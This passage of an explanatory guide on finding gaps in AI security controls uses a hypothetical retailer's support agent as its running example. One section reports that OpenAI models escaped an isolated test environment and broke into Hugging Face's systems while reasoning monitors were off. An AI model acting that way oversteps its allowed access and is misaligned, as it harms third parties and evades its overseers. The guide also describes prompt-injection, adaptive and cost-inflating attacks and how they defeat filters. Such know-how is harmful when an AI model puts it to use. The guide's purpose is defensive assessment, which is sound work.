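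At each hook, the agent's software reports what is happening to a separate program, the Guardian Agent. The Guardian returns one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. The text of the *Agent Control Standard* defines 16 hooks, but a platform can conform without offering all of them:

| When the hook acts | Number | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| A session starts or ends | 2 | Yes |
| A user's message or another trigger arrives | 2 | At least one |
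| Before and after a tool call | 2 | Yes |
| The agent replies | 1 | Yes |
| The agent retrieves documents, or reads or writes memory | 3 | Recommended |
| A turn starts or ends | 2 | Recommended |
| Before and after the software condenses the conversation | 2 | Recommended |
| A subordinate agent starts or stops | 2 | Recommended |

The injected email would go through the hook for incoming messages, where the retailer could attach its filter. If the filter missed it, the model's request for a £400 refund would still have to go through the hook for tool calls. A rule there could enforce the approval limit by returning "ask" for any refund above £50. Platforms must also keep a running record of each session, so another rule could add up the session's refunds and catch some split refunds.

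The poisoned forum post is harder to stop, because the standard only recommends the hook for retrieved documents. A platform could conform without giving the retailer a place to screen posts before the model reads them. The retailer could instead use the hook for replies, with a rule that blocks links to unfamiliar websites. In either case the retailer has to write the rule, because a platform can conform without any controls attached to its hooks.

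### The same controls, with different gaps

The retailer's matrix has five controls, counting the repeat-refund alert that nobody switched on. Sorting those five into each drawing gives four different sets of gaps:

| Drawing | Parts | Parts with no control | Share with a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own | 5 | Retrieval store | 80% |
| MAESTRO | 7 | Data operations, deployment and infrastructure, security and compliance | 57% |
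| CoSAI risk map, by area | 4 | Data, infrastructure | 50% |
| Google's design for agents | 4 | Reasoning core, response rendering | 50% |

Some of these placements are debatable. In MAESTRO, the filter counts at layer 3, where it screens the agent's input. Layer 6 stays empty because nothing protects the filter itself from evasion. In Google's design, the instruction to treat email as data counts under perception because Google puts system instructions there. Counting it under the reasoning core instead would raise that score to 75%.

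The retailer's one obvious gap, the retrieval store, shows up in only two of the four architectures. CoSAI groups retrieved content with tools and memory, inside the model and application areas, and the retailer has controls in both areas. Google's orchestration part also combines retrieved content with tools, so the approval limit on refunds makes that part count as covered. In both architectures, the refund control hides the fact that nothing controls forum posts. Scoring the smaller components separately would show the gap again.

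Other drawings show gaps that the retailer's own drawing has no column for. Using MAESTRO would lead the retailer to ask who secures the servers. Google's design includes response rendering, which suggests that the retailer could also defend against the poisoned answer by checking the links in a reply before the customer sees it. The data area in CoSAI's map is empty too, but that is mostly the supplier's concern because the retailer doesn't train a model.

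### Threats that cross layers

Some threats span several layers. Huang describes an attacker who breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4) and uses that access to plant false data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the foundation model at its next update (layer 1). This attack has no obvious cell in a matrix, because the team could enter it at layer 4, where it starts, at layer 1, where it ends, or at all three layers.

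Huang lists five kinds of cross-layer threat:

- *Supply chain attacks*: a compromised part in one layer, such as a library, affects others.
- *Lateral movement*: an attacker moves from one layer to another.
- *Privilege escalation*: someone gains unauthorized rights in one layer and uses them elsewhere.
- *Data leakage*: one layer exposes another's data.
- *Goal misalignment cascades*: one agent's corrupted goal spreads to other agents.

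CoSAI's drawing does not list supply chain threats separately because they can affect nearly every stage, though CoSAI plans to add them. This keeps the drawing readable, but a team that copies its columns from the drawing could miss an important group of threats.

Problems can also arise between two layers that each work as designed. The retailer's email intake accepts messages from anyone without verifying the sender's address. The identity check in the tools layer then compares that address with the one on the order, so a stranger who forges the customer's address can see the order. A review that examines each layer separately could pass both, because neither has an obvious fault on its own.

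The simplest remedy is to give each cross-layer threat its own row, listing the layers on its path and the controls in the order the attack would reach them. For the forged address, the path runs from email intake to tools, with no control at the first step and a faulty one at the second. The team should also write down what each layer assumes about its input and check that an earlier layer ensures each assumption holds. Ticking every layer on the path is less useful, because three ticks could mean three separate controls or one control counted three times.

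### Choosing a drawing

Each extra layer adds a cell for every threat, so the retailer's five threats make 25 cells in its own drawing, 35 in MAESTRO and 50 in the ten-layer version. A larger table takes longer to complete and has more cells that don't apply, but merging layers can hide a gap, as it did with the retrieval store. A layer, like a row, is worth splitting when a control on one part of it does nothing for another part. The retailer should therefore keep tools and retrieved documents separate, but it doesn't need separate columns for looking up orders and looking up customers if the same check protects both.

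The drawing also has to fit the system. The retailer can ignore at least four of the 13 threats in MAESTRO's top layer, including fake reviews and manipulated prices, because they concern marketplaces of agents. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, considers a flight-booking assistant that at first only retrieves data. It finds that MAESTRO works well once the assistant also has access to outside vendors, approval processes and employee records. The retailer's agent is somewhere in between, so Google's four parts would probably be easier to start with, with orchestration split into tools, memory and retrieved content. The retailer would need to add columns for monitoring and infrastructure.

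Layers run by a supplier are the hardest to fill in honestly. Google notes that many consumers use a model over the internet and don't store or serve it themselves, so the risks of storing and serving it fall mainly to whoever does. The retailer could delete these layers, but then its matrix would no longer show how much it depends on the supplier. It could tick them because the supplier says it has controls, but the ticks would show only claimed coverage. CoSAI lists two risks of fully managed AI services: limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data, and dependence on the provider's safety systems.

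It is better to mark these cells "supplier" and record the evidence, such as a test report with its date and the model version it covers. The retailer can also test from the outside by switching off its own filter in a test copy of the system and resending the twenty trial emails. If the agent refuses fifteen, something in the remaining layers works against those emails. The retailer still won't know whether the model resisted them, the retailer's instruction helped, or the supplier has a hidden filter.

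Any such test result may no longer apply after the supplier changes the model. The Agent Control Standard has an optional inventory of an agent's models, tools and data sources, and a further option requires the agent's software to report every change during a session. With both, the retailer could learn that the model has changed since the test, if the supplier discloses the new version.

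## Finding layers with no control

Most of the blank cells in the retailer's matrix don't need a control, but two of the retailer's weaknesses don't appear as blanks. The matrix leaves out the cost of processing a flood of long emails, and the repeat-refund alert fills a cell although nobody switched it on.

### Four kinds of gap

- A *missing threat* could harm the system but has no row in the matrix.
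- An *empty cell* is a gap where a listed threat passes through a layer and no control there acts on it.
- An *empty layer* is one where the organization runs no control against any threat that can arise there.
- An *idle control* is one that the organization has but isn't running in the environment it is assessing.

| Gap | Retailer's example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing threat | Long emails run up the computing bill | Compare the list with other catalogues and past incidents |
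| Empty cell | Email intake accepts a forged sender address | Follow the threat from layer to layer |
| Empty layer | Nothing screens the retrieval store | Read down the columns |
| Idle control | The repeat-refund alert is switched off | Look for evidence that the control runs |

Missing threats and idle controls both inflate claimed coverage, because missing threats are left out of the denominator and idle controls still count in the numerator.

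Reading down the columns can also reveal a missing threat. If the retailer had never thought of the poisoned answer, the retrieval store's column would still be blank, which might prompt someone to ask what could go wrong there.

### The procedure

A team can look for all four gaps in six steps:

1. List every AI system, with a separate entry for each environment it runs in.
2. Draw the layers of each system and the data that flows between them.
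3. Enter a control only if there is evidence that it runs in that environment.
4. Read the table by layer as well as by threat.
5. Trace the routes from each untrusted source to each harmful outcome.
6. Name an owner for every gap.

### Listing the systems

A system missing from the inventory gets no matrix, so all its gaps stay hidden. Even organizations legally required to keep an inventory find it difficult. GAO, the US government's audit office, examined 20 federal agencies' lists of AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data.

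The label on an inventory entry can matter as much as the entry itself, because relabelling a system changes which controls it must have without changing what it can do. US agencies must apply minimum risk practices to certain AI uses they class as "high-impact", or stop using them. The 2025 federal inventory has 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026). FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the health department gave the label to two of its nearly 450 uses and demoted several others. FedScoop also found that some agencies removed the label from uses around the compliance deadline. They may have had good reasons, since agencies do different work and the definition leaves room for judgement.

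The retailer's inventory has three entries. The first is the live support agent. The second is the test copy, in which engineers switched off the injection filter to see how much protection the supplier's model gave. The third is a free chatbot that two employees use to draft replies, pasting in customers' emails. Nobody approved the chatbot, and it would not appear on any diagram of the support agent.

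### Drawing data flows and checking for evidence

The retailer can reuse its five-layer drawing for the support agent, adding an arrow for each data flow and noting who can write to it. Outsiders can write emails and forum posts, while only staff can write policy pages. Three outcomes could harm the retailer or its customers: a refund, a reply and a computing bill.

Next, an engineer looks for evidence that each control is running:

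| Control | Evidence from the live agent | Enter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | It blocked a message yesterday | Yes |
| Instruction to treat email as data | It is in the current system prompt | Yes |
| Identity check | The log has results from this week | Yes |
| Approval limit | Staff approved nine refunds this month | Yes |
| Repeat-refund alert | A design document | No |

Evidence should be recent and come from the environment being assessed. A log entry or an export of the current settings is enough, but a policy or design document only shows that someone intended to run the control. The identity check goes into the table even though a forged address defeats it, because this step records only which controls are running.

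The engineer repeats the exercise for the test copy. It turns out that colleagues had also removed the approval limit there, so that trial refunds wouldn't have to wait for staff:

| Layer | Live agent | Test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Email intake | Injection filter | None |
| Model | Instruction to treat email as data | Instruction to treat email as data |
| Retrieval store | None | None |
| Tools | Approval limit, identity check | Identity check |
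| Monitoring | None | None |
| **Layers with a running control** | **3 of 5** | **2 of 5** |

The monitoring layer is now empty because the alert was its only control. The agent still writes logs, but nobody reads them, so they don't detect anything. The test copy is harmless if its refund tool only simulates payments. If someone connected the tool to the real payment account, an attacker could use an injected email to obtain the full £400, and the matrix for the live agent wouldn't show the problem.

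### Tracing attack routes

With two sources that outsiders can write to and three harmful outcomes, the live agent has six routes to check:

| From | To | Running controls on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Refund | Injection filter, instruction, approval limit |
| Email | Reply that reveals an order | Identity check, which a forged address defeats |
| Email | Computing bill | None |
| Forum post | Refund | Approval limit |
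| Forum post | Reply with a fraudulent link | None |
| Forum post | Computing bill | None |

Half of the routes have no running control designed for the threat. The route from a forum post to a refund is less protected than the original matrix suggests. The retailer defined an injected refund as one that starts with an email, and it wrote both its filter and its instruction to the model for emails. A forum post with the same hidden text would avoid both controls. The approval limit would still stop a £400 refund, but not a £49 one.

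Listing sources and outcomes separately is an easy way to find missing threats, because the team has to consider combinations that nobody has reported yet. This gets harder as systems grow. An agent with ten sources and ten tools has 100 routes, many of which pass through other agents. A team with that many routes could start with those that end in an action it can't reverse.

### Naming an owner

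An owner needs enough authority to fix the gap, accept it or switch off the part of the system that has it. The retailer might record these decisions:

| Gap | Kind | Owner | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of long emails or posts | Missing threat | Head of IT | Set a daily spending cap |
| Refund triggered by a forum post | Missing threat | Payments manager | Block refunds in any session that reads a post |
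| Forged sender address | Empty cell | Email administrator | Verify senders at intake |
| Unscreened forum posts | Empty layer | Forum manager | Stop loading new posts until a filter is ready |
| Repeat-refund alert | Idle control | Payments manager | Switch it on and decide who receives it |

Each entry also needs a date for the next check. Accepting a gap can be reasonable, but the entry should name the person who accepted it, so that readers can tell an accepted risk from one that nobody noticed.

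### What researchers have and haven't studied

Some gaps are hard to fill because few people have worked on a defence. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of language models that companies rent as a cloud service, which is how the retailer gets its model. The 120 comprise 52 studies of attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 defences. The review divides such a service into five layers:

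| Layer | What happens there | Who runs it for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply and customization | The supplier trains the model or adapts it for a customer | Supplier |
| Inference runtime | Shared hardware runs requests from many customers | Supplier |
| Interface and metering | Software checks callers, enforces limits and calculates bills | Supplier |
| Context assembly | An application combines instructions, emails, documents and tool results | Retailer |
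| Output and downstream use | People read replies, and tools carry out actions | Retailer |

The retailer's drawing puts the top three layers in a single column called "model". This hides threats such as another customer on the same hardware learning what is in the retailer's prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also define six security goals and count the studies of each. A study can count towards more than one goal:

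| Goal | What it requires | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Outsiders can't copy the model or read the system prompt | 25 |
| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, documents and training data stay private | 46 |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its policies and the right instructions | 53 |
| Service integrity | The customer gets the model and the bill it agreed to | 7 |
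| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and costs stay bounded | 5 |
| Accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs and audit behaviour | 5 |

The last three goals together appear in only 16 studies, or 13.3%. The defences are just as uneven when sorted by attacker. Adding up the entries in the review's table of defences gives these totals, with two defences counted twice because they address two kinds of attacker:

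| Attacker | Defences |
|---|---|
| A user who can only send queries | 20 |
| The provider, or a company in between | 20 |
| Someone who plants content that the model reads | 10 |
| A customer who fine-tunes the model | 1 |
| Someone who observes timing or encrypted traffic | 1 |
| A supply chain attacker | 0 |

None of the 50 defences addresses availability and cost, although the OWASP list and ATLAS both include attacks that run up costs. One such attack, OverThink, would work through the retailer's forum. The attacker plants a puzzle in a document, and a model that reasons before answering spends a long time on it, which adds to the bill of whoever pays for the request. The model still gives the right answer. In the study that introduced OverThink, the attack slowed responses to one set of questions by up to 46 times.

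The review also includes no defence for the supply chain, though one study it covers found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Leakage between customers has one defence, SafeKV. Providers save work by caching the beginning of a prompt, so a second request that starts with the same text gets a faster answer. An attacker on the same service can guess the start of the retailer's system prompt and use the response time to check the guess. An audit in the second half of 2024 detected caching at eight of 17 commercial providers, and seven of those eight shared the cache between users. SafeKV shares only the parts of the cache that a detector classifies as non-sensitive. It stopped more than 94% of timing attacks on average, but its developers didn't test the detector against attackers who adapt to it.

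#### Checking which model answered

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity with two conditions that have to hold for every request *x*:

D(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε

amount billed for *x* = published price of the tokens used on *x*

Here *S*(*x*) is the service's possible answers and their probabilities, and *M*\*(*x*) is the same for the model in the contract. D measures how much they differ, and ε allows for harmless variation between machines. A provider that quietly substitutes a cheaper model breaks the first condition if the answers differ by more than ε. A provider breaks the second if it bills for 900 tokens (the pieces of text that providers count for billing) after using 600.

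A customer can't detect either violation from individual answers. In mid-2024, an audit tested 31 services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave measurably different answers from the originals. Customers can run the same statistical test themselves, but they need a copy of the original model. For a closed model, they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. The test can't check whether the bill is correct.

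Standards don't fill this gap. Zhou and colleagues compared their goals with seven groups of frameworks and regulations, including the 2025 OWASP list, ATLAS and the EU AI Act. None requires a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether the token count is right. The retailer could try to write such a requirement into its contract, but would still need the supplier's cooperation to check compliance.

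#### Gaps in research and gaps in a company

These are gaps in the research literature, not in any particular company's defences. The retailer can cap its daily spending or reject unsigned model files without waiting for an academic study. The ten published defences against planted content protect only companies that use them.

The review can still help find candidates for an empty cell, because it records who can deploy each defence. Customers can deploy 20 of the 50 without the provider's help, including seven of the ten against planted content. One of the seven, RobustRAG, could help fill the empty cell for the retailer's retrieval store. It gets a separate answer from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers, so that a limited number of corrupted passages can't change the result. It would help less if an attacker had written most of the posts on a subject. Customers would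 find it harder to protect themselves against a dishonest provider, because they can't deploy any of the ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms for this on their own.

Only 15 of the 50 defences were also tested on a commercial service, compared with 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies. Of the 20 defences aimed at behavioural integrity, five had a full test against an adaptive attacker.

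The counts are limited because the search covered work only up to June 2026 and favoured well-known venues. Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies of behavioural integrity, so its true share of the field is probably larger than 44%. They tried to find every study on the neglected goals but treat those counts as lower bounds. A second coder checked 30 of the 120 studies. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.71 on whether a defence had faced adaptive attacks to 0.94 on the type of study.

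### What organizations report running

Surveys give a rough idea of how common missing controls are, but each one measures something different. The 2026 edition of IBM's yearly data breach study covers 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of them used access controls on their AI models and data. About one in five had a breach involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The corresponding figures a year earlier were 13% and 97% (IBM, 2025).

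Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full study, compares how many organizations had each of six governance controls in the two editions:

| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |
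| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

Five of the six fell, but the table doesn't show that any organization dropped a control, because IBM's partner, the Ponemon Institute, draws a new sample each year. Audits like those in the fifth row might find the free chatbot used by the retailer's employees. Unapproved AI tools had been involved in a security incident at 43% of organizations.

AI policies raise a problem similar to that of the retailer's design document. About 32% had a finished policy, 33% were still writing one and 35% had none. A team that counted drafts would report that 65% had a policy.

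The 40% isn't a reliable estimate for companies in general, because the sample isn't random. Every organization in it had suffered a breach, and the researchers say it leans towards organizations with mature security programmes. Respondents also described their own controls, and IBM sells the kinds of products that the results favour.

The UK government's survey is better for that purpose because it uses a representative sample. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks, or about 7% of all businesses. A third of the group had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The group includes businesses that were only considering AI, so the share with practices may be higher among those already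 using it. The standard is also low, since a single written rule could count as a practice or process.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented the safety features of 30 widely used AI agent products as of December 31, 2025. Nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation, and nine had no documented guardrails (the two groups may overlap). Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them. Developers had published nothing for 135 of the index's 240 safety entries.

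Those numbers reflect what developers disclose rather than what they run, because Staufer and colleagues used public information and developers' corrections and did no testing. They write "None found" where they found no information and reserve "None" for confirmed absence. A coverage matrix needs the same distinction. If the retailer's supplier doesn't mention a filter, the entry should be "unknown" and shouldn't count towards deployed coverage until the supplier says whether it has one.

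In the index, seven of the 13 products for building business agents describe optional guardrails that the customer can set up, but no sandboxing. A company could buy such a product and count guardrails as a control because the brochure lists them, but never switch them on. Buyers therefore have a reason to check their own settings.

### Safeguards missing from OpenAI's test environment

An idle control contributed to one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI had several safeguards that might have prevented or limited this, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe what was and wasn't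 in place:

| Control | Where OpenAI used it | In the July tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Customer products | Off, on purpose |
| System prompts that tell the model to stay within bounds | Customer products | Absent |
| Automatic review of risky tool calls | Customer products | Absent |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Many training runs, most internal use of coding agents | Absent |
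| Isolation from the internet | Test environment | Present |
| Security alerts | Research environment | Present |

A matrix for the whole company could have ticked all six rows. One for the test environment would have ticked two.

OpenAI had a sensible reason to switch off the classifiers. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, and it couldn't learn much about a model's ability if the model refused to attempt a task. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because software that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff wouldn't lower the score. When an organization turns off one control for a test, it should decide separately whether each of the others needs to be off too.

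After the incident, OpenAI estimated what the missing safeguards would have done. In a new test, models given the production instructions and software were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

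These estimates are plausible, but OpenAI produced them itself, with hindsight, and describes some of the experiments as preliminary. The monitor in the estimate is the version OpenAI used in August, which may have been better than the one it had in July. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

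OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity from an earlier run of these tests, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In late May, a different team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant the agents' behaviour was.

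OpenAI's changes address both the idle monitor and the lack of clear ownership. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at or above a set capability level use tools in training or evaluation. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also specifying which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI still runs its hacking tests without the blocking classifiers, so it relies on isolation and monitoring to make those tests safe.

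## Controls that exist and controls that work

A control can run every day and still fail, as the retailer's identity check does whenever someone forges a sender address. To turn deployed coverage into tested coverage, a team has to stage an attack or a failure and see what the control does. The result depends heavily on how the team sets up the test.

The team first needs to know what happens without the control. The retailer's filter stopped 17 of 20 trial emails, but if the agent refuses 15 of the same emails with the filter off, only five were dangerous. Three emails got past the filter, so it stopped between two and five of the dangerous ones, a much weaker result than 17 out of 20.

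Twenty emails is also a small sample. Even if real attacks resemble the trial emails, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's success rate runs from 64% to 95%.

### Testing one set of defences at a time

Alexandre Maiorano, in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to find out which defences stop which attacks. The experiment used 17 probes (scripted attacks) from five categories of the 2025 OWASP list, and four targets. Each target was a stub, a small program that imitates a chatbot without containing a language model:

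- *No defences.* The stub gives away its system prompt, some planted secrets and a list of its tools.
- *Refusal filter.* It rejects any message that matches one of eight patterns typical of known attacks.
- *Budget controls.* They cap the length of replies, allow only one model, and accept at most five requests per second from one address.
- *All controls.* This target has the filter and the budget controls. It also requires a login to see the tools, and it removes passwords and personal data from text.

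Maiorano counted findings, meaning pieces of evidence that an attack had worked. One probe can produce several findings because the scanner sends it to several addresses on the target.

| 2025 category | Probes | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
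| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

The totals for the four targets fall from 40 to 25 to 6 to 0. Only the last target has both the refusal filter and the budget controls. The others have at most one of the two, so the sequence doesn't show the effect of adding defences one at a time.

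Maiorano ran the scanner ten times against each target and got the same counts every time. The repetition adds little confidence, because a stub gives the same reply to the same message. Repeated runs would matter more with a real model, whose replies vary.

### The rate limit that hid a data leak

The budget controls appear to stop four of the five kinds of attack, including data leaks, although nothing in them protects data. The probes for sensitive information sent several requests in a row, so the limit of five requests per second cut them off before the leak could happen.

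The rate limit also hid other weaknesses. The scanner sent all 17 probes from one address, so after a burst of requests used up the allowance, the target rejected the probes that followed, including prompt injections it had no other way to stop. A team that scored this target from its test results would report 80% tested coverage, even though the target's controls were designed for only one category in five.

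Maiorano noticed the problem because the expected result for every probe on every target was fixed before the first run. Of the 20 combinations of category and target, 17 came out as predicted. The other three were all on the target with budget controls, where the probes for injection, data leaks and system prompt leakage were expected to succeed but recorded no successes. Without the predictions, the target would have appeared to resist those attacks.

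If a control stops a threat only by accident, someone can remove that protection without realizing it. Maiorano gives the example of a company that raises its rate limit for heavy users and unknowingly reopens the leak. Even if the limit stays the same, an attacker can avoid it by sending requests slowly.

The retailer could make the same mistake. If its mail server accepts ten messages a minute from one sender and the testers send all twenty trial emails at once, the server may reject half of them before they reach the filter. The testers should check which control stopped each email, and send the emails at the pace a patient attacker would use.

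### What happened when the attacks were reworded

A second experiment used a larger set of 60 attacks from the same five categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model rewrote each one five times, with instructions to keep its purpose and avoid its telltale words. Maiorano then sent the originals and the 300 rewritten versions to the targets. The refusal filter is meant to catch two of the categories:

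| Category | Originals blocked | Rewritten versions blocked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 15 percentage points |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 25 percentage points |

Both drops are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the samples are small. The confidence interval for the 25% runs from 7% to 59%.

The low rates in the first column matter more than the drops. In the first experiment the same filter eliminated every injection finding, but here it blocked only a fifth of the injection attacks before anyone had reworded them. The first test was easier because at least five of the six injection probes used tricks that the filter's patterns cover, such as asking the model to enter "developer mode".

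The target with all the controls, which had no findings in the first experiment, blocked 10% of the original attacks and 2% of the rewritten ones. These rates somewhat understate its protection because the test counted only rejected messages, not passwords removed from replies or tools hidden behind a login.

Budget controls probably resist rewording, since a cap on reply length works the same way however an attacker words the message. Maiorano reaches this conclusion because the controls' block rate didn't fall when attacks were reworded, but the rate couldn't have fallen, because it was already zero for the original attacks. An earlier run had shown a block rate of at least 98%, but Maiorano then added a pause between requests and found that the rate limit had produced nearly all of it.

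Maiorano also put Gemini behind the full set of controls and found exactly the same block rates as with the stub, which suggests that the model's own safety training added nothing. I am cautious about that result because the test recognized a refusal by the filter's stock phrase, "cannot help with that", so it could have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

The experiments have other limits. One author ran them, using simple targets and a single model to reword the attacks. The study leaves out the other five OWASP categories because they need different kinds of target; testing data poisoning, for example, needs a system that is trained on data. The most useful part of the study is its method, which other teams can copy by testing each defence alone, predicting the results, and then rewording the attacks.

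### Attackers who know the defence

Rewording is a mild test, because the model doing the rewording doesn't know what the filter looks for. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester knows the defence and keeps adjusting the attack until it works. Defences that do very well against a fixed list of attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks did much better:

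| Defence | Type | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO | Changes to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Extra training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Extra training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 95% |
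| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Bypassed in every case |

For comparison, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the defence and 95% of the time when they did. Keeping the defence secret helped a little, but most attacks still succeeded.

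More than 500 people competed online to break the defences. Together, they succeeded on every case in a selected set, while an automated attack succeeded on 69%. A team that relies only on an automated scanner may therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find.

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions about agents. It tested eight defences on 100 cases, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. One detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught only 1% of the adaptive attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

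These numbers aren't forecasts for the retailer. Zhan and colleagues used two small open models and gave the attacker full access to the agent and its defences. Someone who can only send emails wouldn't have that access. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed attackers plenty of computing power, and they warn against comparing the defences with each other because the tests differed. The models in both studies are now out of date.

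I haven't found a later study that overturns these results. Newer test sets exist, such as *AutoDojo* (2026), a generative benchmark for defences against prompt injection in agents. But the review by Zhou and colleagues showed that most defences of model behaviour still lack a full test of this kind.

A detector that fails against experts can still be worth running. Nasr and colleagues note that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy. Suppose the retailer's filter stops 85% of attacks copied from the internet and 10% of adaptive ones. If one attacker in five adapts, the filter stops 70% of attacks (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 10% if every attacker adapts.

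Even an attacker who learns nothing gets more than one try. If each email has a 15% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* emails does is:

1 − 0.85^*k*

That is 56% for five emails and 80% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this.

### Do security products with the same label detect the same thing?

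Conventional security has had this problem for longer. *Endpoint detection* products monitor computers for signs of intrusion, using thousands of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. Vendors label the rules with ATT&CK techniques, and many advertise how much of ATT&CK their product covers.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared the rules of three commercial products as they stood in October 2022. ATT&CK had 191 techniques at the time:

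| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Counting only high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

The last column leaves out rules that the vendor scored as low or medium risk. Analysts are less likely to follow up on alerts from those rules, so the products may offer only about half of the coverage they appear to have.

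To check whether the labels meant the same thing in different products, the researchers compared rules for the same named threat, such as a particular piece of malware. At least two products mentioned 37 of the same threats, and all three mentioned nine. For those nine, agreement on the labels was "generally poor". The vendors often chose different but equally reasonable labels, because one attack can illustrate several techniques.

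Two products that claim to cover the same technique don't necessarily detect the same behaviour, so a buyer can't assume that green squares in their heat maps mean the same thing. A missing label doesn't prove a gap either, since a product may detect the attack under a different name.

A single rule can also count as coverage of many techniques. One Splunk rule looks for certain system programs starting PowerShell, a Windows command tool. The rule is labeled with six techniques, so it can add as many as six to the product's coverage, although it detects only one way of carrying out each.

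Complete coverage wouldn't necessarily be better. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues concluded that 21 of these have no effective method of detection, often because a rule would raise too many false alarms. Others happen outside the systems the product monitors, such as an attacker reading the company's social media. A vendor could write poor rules for all 53 and advertise a higher coverage score.

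The study compared the text and labels of rules without attacking any computers, but evidence from live tests supports the same conclusion. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) analysed MITRE's own tests of security products and found that how much of a given technique the products detected varied widely from one evaluation to another. It concludes that techniques are "too coarse-grained" to measure detection, and recommends counting the different ways of carrying out each one.

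### MITRE's proposal for measuring detection quality

MITRE has now proposed such a measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes recording *implementation coverage* and *detection quality* for each technique instead of a single colour.

An *implementation* is a distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can make Windows run a program at a set time by using PowerShell, typing a command, or editing the registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, implementation coverage is 2/8, even though a heat map would show the technique as covered.

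Detection quality has two parts:

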